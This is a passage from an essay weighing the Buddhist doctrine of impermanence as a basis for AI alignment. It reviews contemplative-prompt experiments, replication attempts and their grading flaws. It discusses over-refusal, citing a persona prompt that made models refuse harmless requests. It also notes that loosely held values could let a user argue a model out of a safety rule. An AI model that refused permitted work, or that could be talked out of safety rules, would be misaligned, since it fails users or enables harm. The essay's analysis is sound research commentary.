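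But a finite harm can be enormous. If a tyranny ruled eight billion people at a time for a million years, and each lived for 80 years, about 100 trillion people would spend their whole lives under it, more than 800 times as many as have ever lived. They would gain nothing from its collapse after their deaths.

People under such a regime would benefit from a good chance that it will fall in their lifetimes, but the doctrine of impermanence implies only that it will fall eventually. Loyal AI soldiers could make the chance of that happening in any given year very small. Impermanence also leaves open what comes next, so a dictatorship could just as well become a worse one.

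The same point about scale counts against the claim that building a good order is futile because it won't last. If a million bad years matter even though they end, so do a million good ones. The doctrine of impermanence therefore gives no reason to prefer a good order to a tyranny or the reverse, so a designer has to compare how likely and how valuable each is.

### An attempt to build impermanence into AI

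Some researchers have tried to turn the teaching into engineering advice. In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (2025), later retitled *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues want AI systems to hold their goals "lightly". They worry that a system could get stuck on one goal, like a climber so determined to reach the top of Everest that he steps over an injured person.

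They propose four principles: mindfulness (the system monitors its own reasoning), emptiness (it treats beliefs and goals as provisional), non-duality (it doesn't set itself against others) and boundless care (it tries to reduce everyone's suffering). They suggest that a system could arrive at emptiness by learning that all things are impermanent and therefore have no lasting essence.

Their reasoning uses Bayesian statistics, in which a system starts with prior beliefs and updates them on evidence. In a volatile world, old information goes out of date quickly, so the system should rely less on its priors and more on what it observes now. They express this with a quantity that the system tries to minimise:

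*F* = ∫ *q*(*s*) log [ *q*(*s*) / ( *p*(*o*|*s*) *p*(*s*)^*α* ) ] d*s*

Here *p*(*s*) is the prior belief that the world is in state *s*, *p*(*o*|*s*) is the probability of the observation *o* in that state, and *q*(*s*) is the updated belief. The number *α* sets how heavily the prior counts. Suppose a system is 99% sure that a plan is safe, then sees evidence that is ten times as likely if the plan is dangerous as if it is safe. With *α* = 1, which is ordinary Bayesian updating, the system is still 91% sure. With *α* = 0.5, it is only about 50% sure. Laukkonen and colleagues treat goals as a kind of prior about action, so a lower *α* would also make the system hold its goals less firmly.

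How far to lower *α* depends on how fast things change. A mountain is impermanent, but that is no reason for a hiker to doubt yesterday's map. The Buddhist doctrine that everything ends doesn't specify a rate of change, so a system would have to estimate volatility from its observations with or without the doctrine.

Lowering *α* also weakens good priors. If a system holds "don't help anyone make a poison" lightly, a clever user may be able to talk it out of that rule with only a moderately good argument. Laukkonen and colleagues rely on boundless care to prevent this. But the system could lose that care if it holds it lightly too, and holding it firmly would exempt at least one value from emptiness. The constitution with a rule for changing its own rules has the same problem.

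### What the tests found

Laukkonen and colleagues tested prompts based on these ideas on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. They ran 100 requests from AILuminate, a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, with no added text and with six additions. GPT-4o also graded the answers from 0 to 100.

| Added prompt | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | – |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | 5.2 |
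| Prior relaxation | 68.9 | 9.4 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 | 11.8 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| All four principles | 74.7 | 15.3 |

The combined prompt raised the average by nearly one standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.96), and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 a large effect. But emptiness, the principle closest to impermanence, had the smallest effect, and the only one that wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.19). Prior relaxation, a more structured version of emptiness, did better. But it also had the model list the harms its answer might cause, which could explain the gain even if the Buddhist idea contributed nothing.

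The grading favoured the contemplative prompts. Harmfulness counted for only 20% of the score, while depth of wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance together counted for 40%. A model told to show compassion will probably sound more empathetic, whether or not its answer is safer. The experiment also had no secular prompt of similar length, such as "think carefully about who might get hurt", so it couldn't show whether the Buddhist content mattered. Laukkonen and colleagues call the experiment a pilot and warn that a system might comply with contemplative principles only superficially.

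The later version of the paper added a test with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. *Prompt-Based Alignment Has a Ceiling*, by a software developer, Shimo, describes an attempt to repeat the test. The paper had reported an extraordinary effect size, above 7. Shimo got 1.11, 0.18 and 0.32 on three small models, but ran only one trial on each, so these figures are very rough.

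More cooperation isn't always better, since an institution that kept cooperating with enemies who betrayed it would not last long. In one of Shimo's results, the model Qwen 2.5, given the contemplative prompt, cooperated in 19 of 20 rounds against an opponent that always betrayed it, and lost by 96 points to 1. Without the prompt, it lost by only 24 to 19.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026), a larger follow-up, provides stronger evidence about safety. It tested the combined contemplative prompt on eight models from six companies, using 300 dangerous scientific requests and, for most of the models, 250 harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" The prompt sharply increased the share of safe answers and led to few extra refusals of harmless requests. Telling a model that it was an accountant who helped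 clients evade taxes also made its answers safer, but largely because it refused many more requests, including harmless ones.

The prompt could improve the strongest models only slightly, because Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol already answered safely nearly every time without it. The other five models answered safely between 36% and 72% of the time without the prompt.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also surveyed the models' stated beliefs. Across the prompts they tried, models that moved towards moral relativism tended to give more safe answers (a correlation of 0.66). The same shift also went with refusing harmless requests (0.53), so the first correlation may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse rather than a benefit of holding values lightly. The researchers stress that these are only correlations.

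Models gave safe answers more often after two copies of the same model had talked freely for 60 messages, and the gains were larger when the conversation turned spiritual. In something close to a substitution test, copies of DeepSeek V4 Flash talked about arithmetic instead, and that model also became harder to misuse. At least some of the benefit evidently came from having a long, calm conversation.

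Other researchers have started applying the approach elsewhere, and *Toward Contemplative LLM* (2026) proposes a framework for AI used in mental health. None of the experiments described here tested whether a model given a mistaken goal would give it up when shown good evidence against it. Refusing to explain how to make a poison is a different skill, and often requires holding firmly to a rule. Laukkonen and colleagues themselves ask for new tests of whether systems will revise their beliefs.

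The experiments are even less informative about institutions. A prompt affects one conversation, whereas a constitution has to work for generations, among people who compete for power and can change or ignore it. If AI systems ran a government, holding goals lightly would conflict with the plan Finnveden and colleagues describe, in which resets and fresh copies keep AI officials faithful to the original values. Officials who reconsidered those values would be a safeguard against the founders' mistakes but also a source of value drift. A tyrant who wanted to stay in power would have good reason not to install them.
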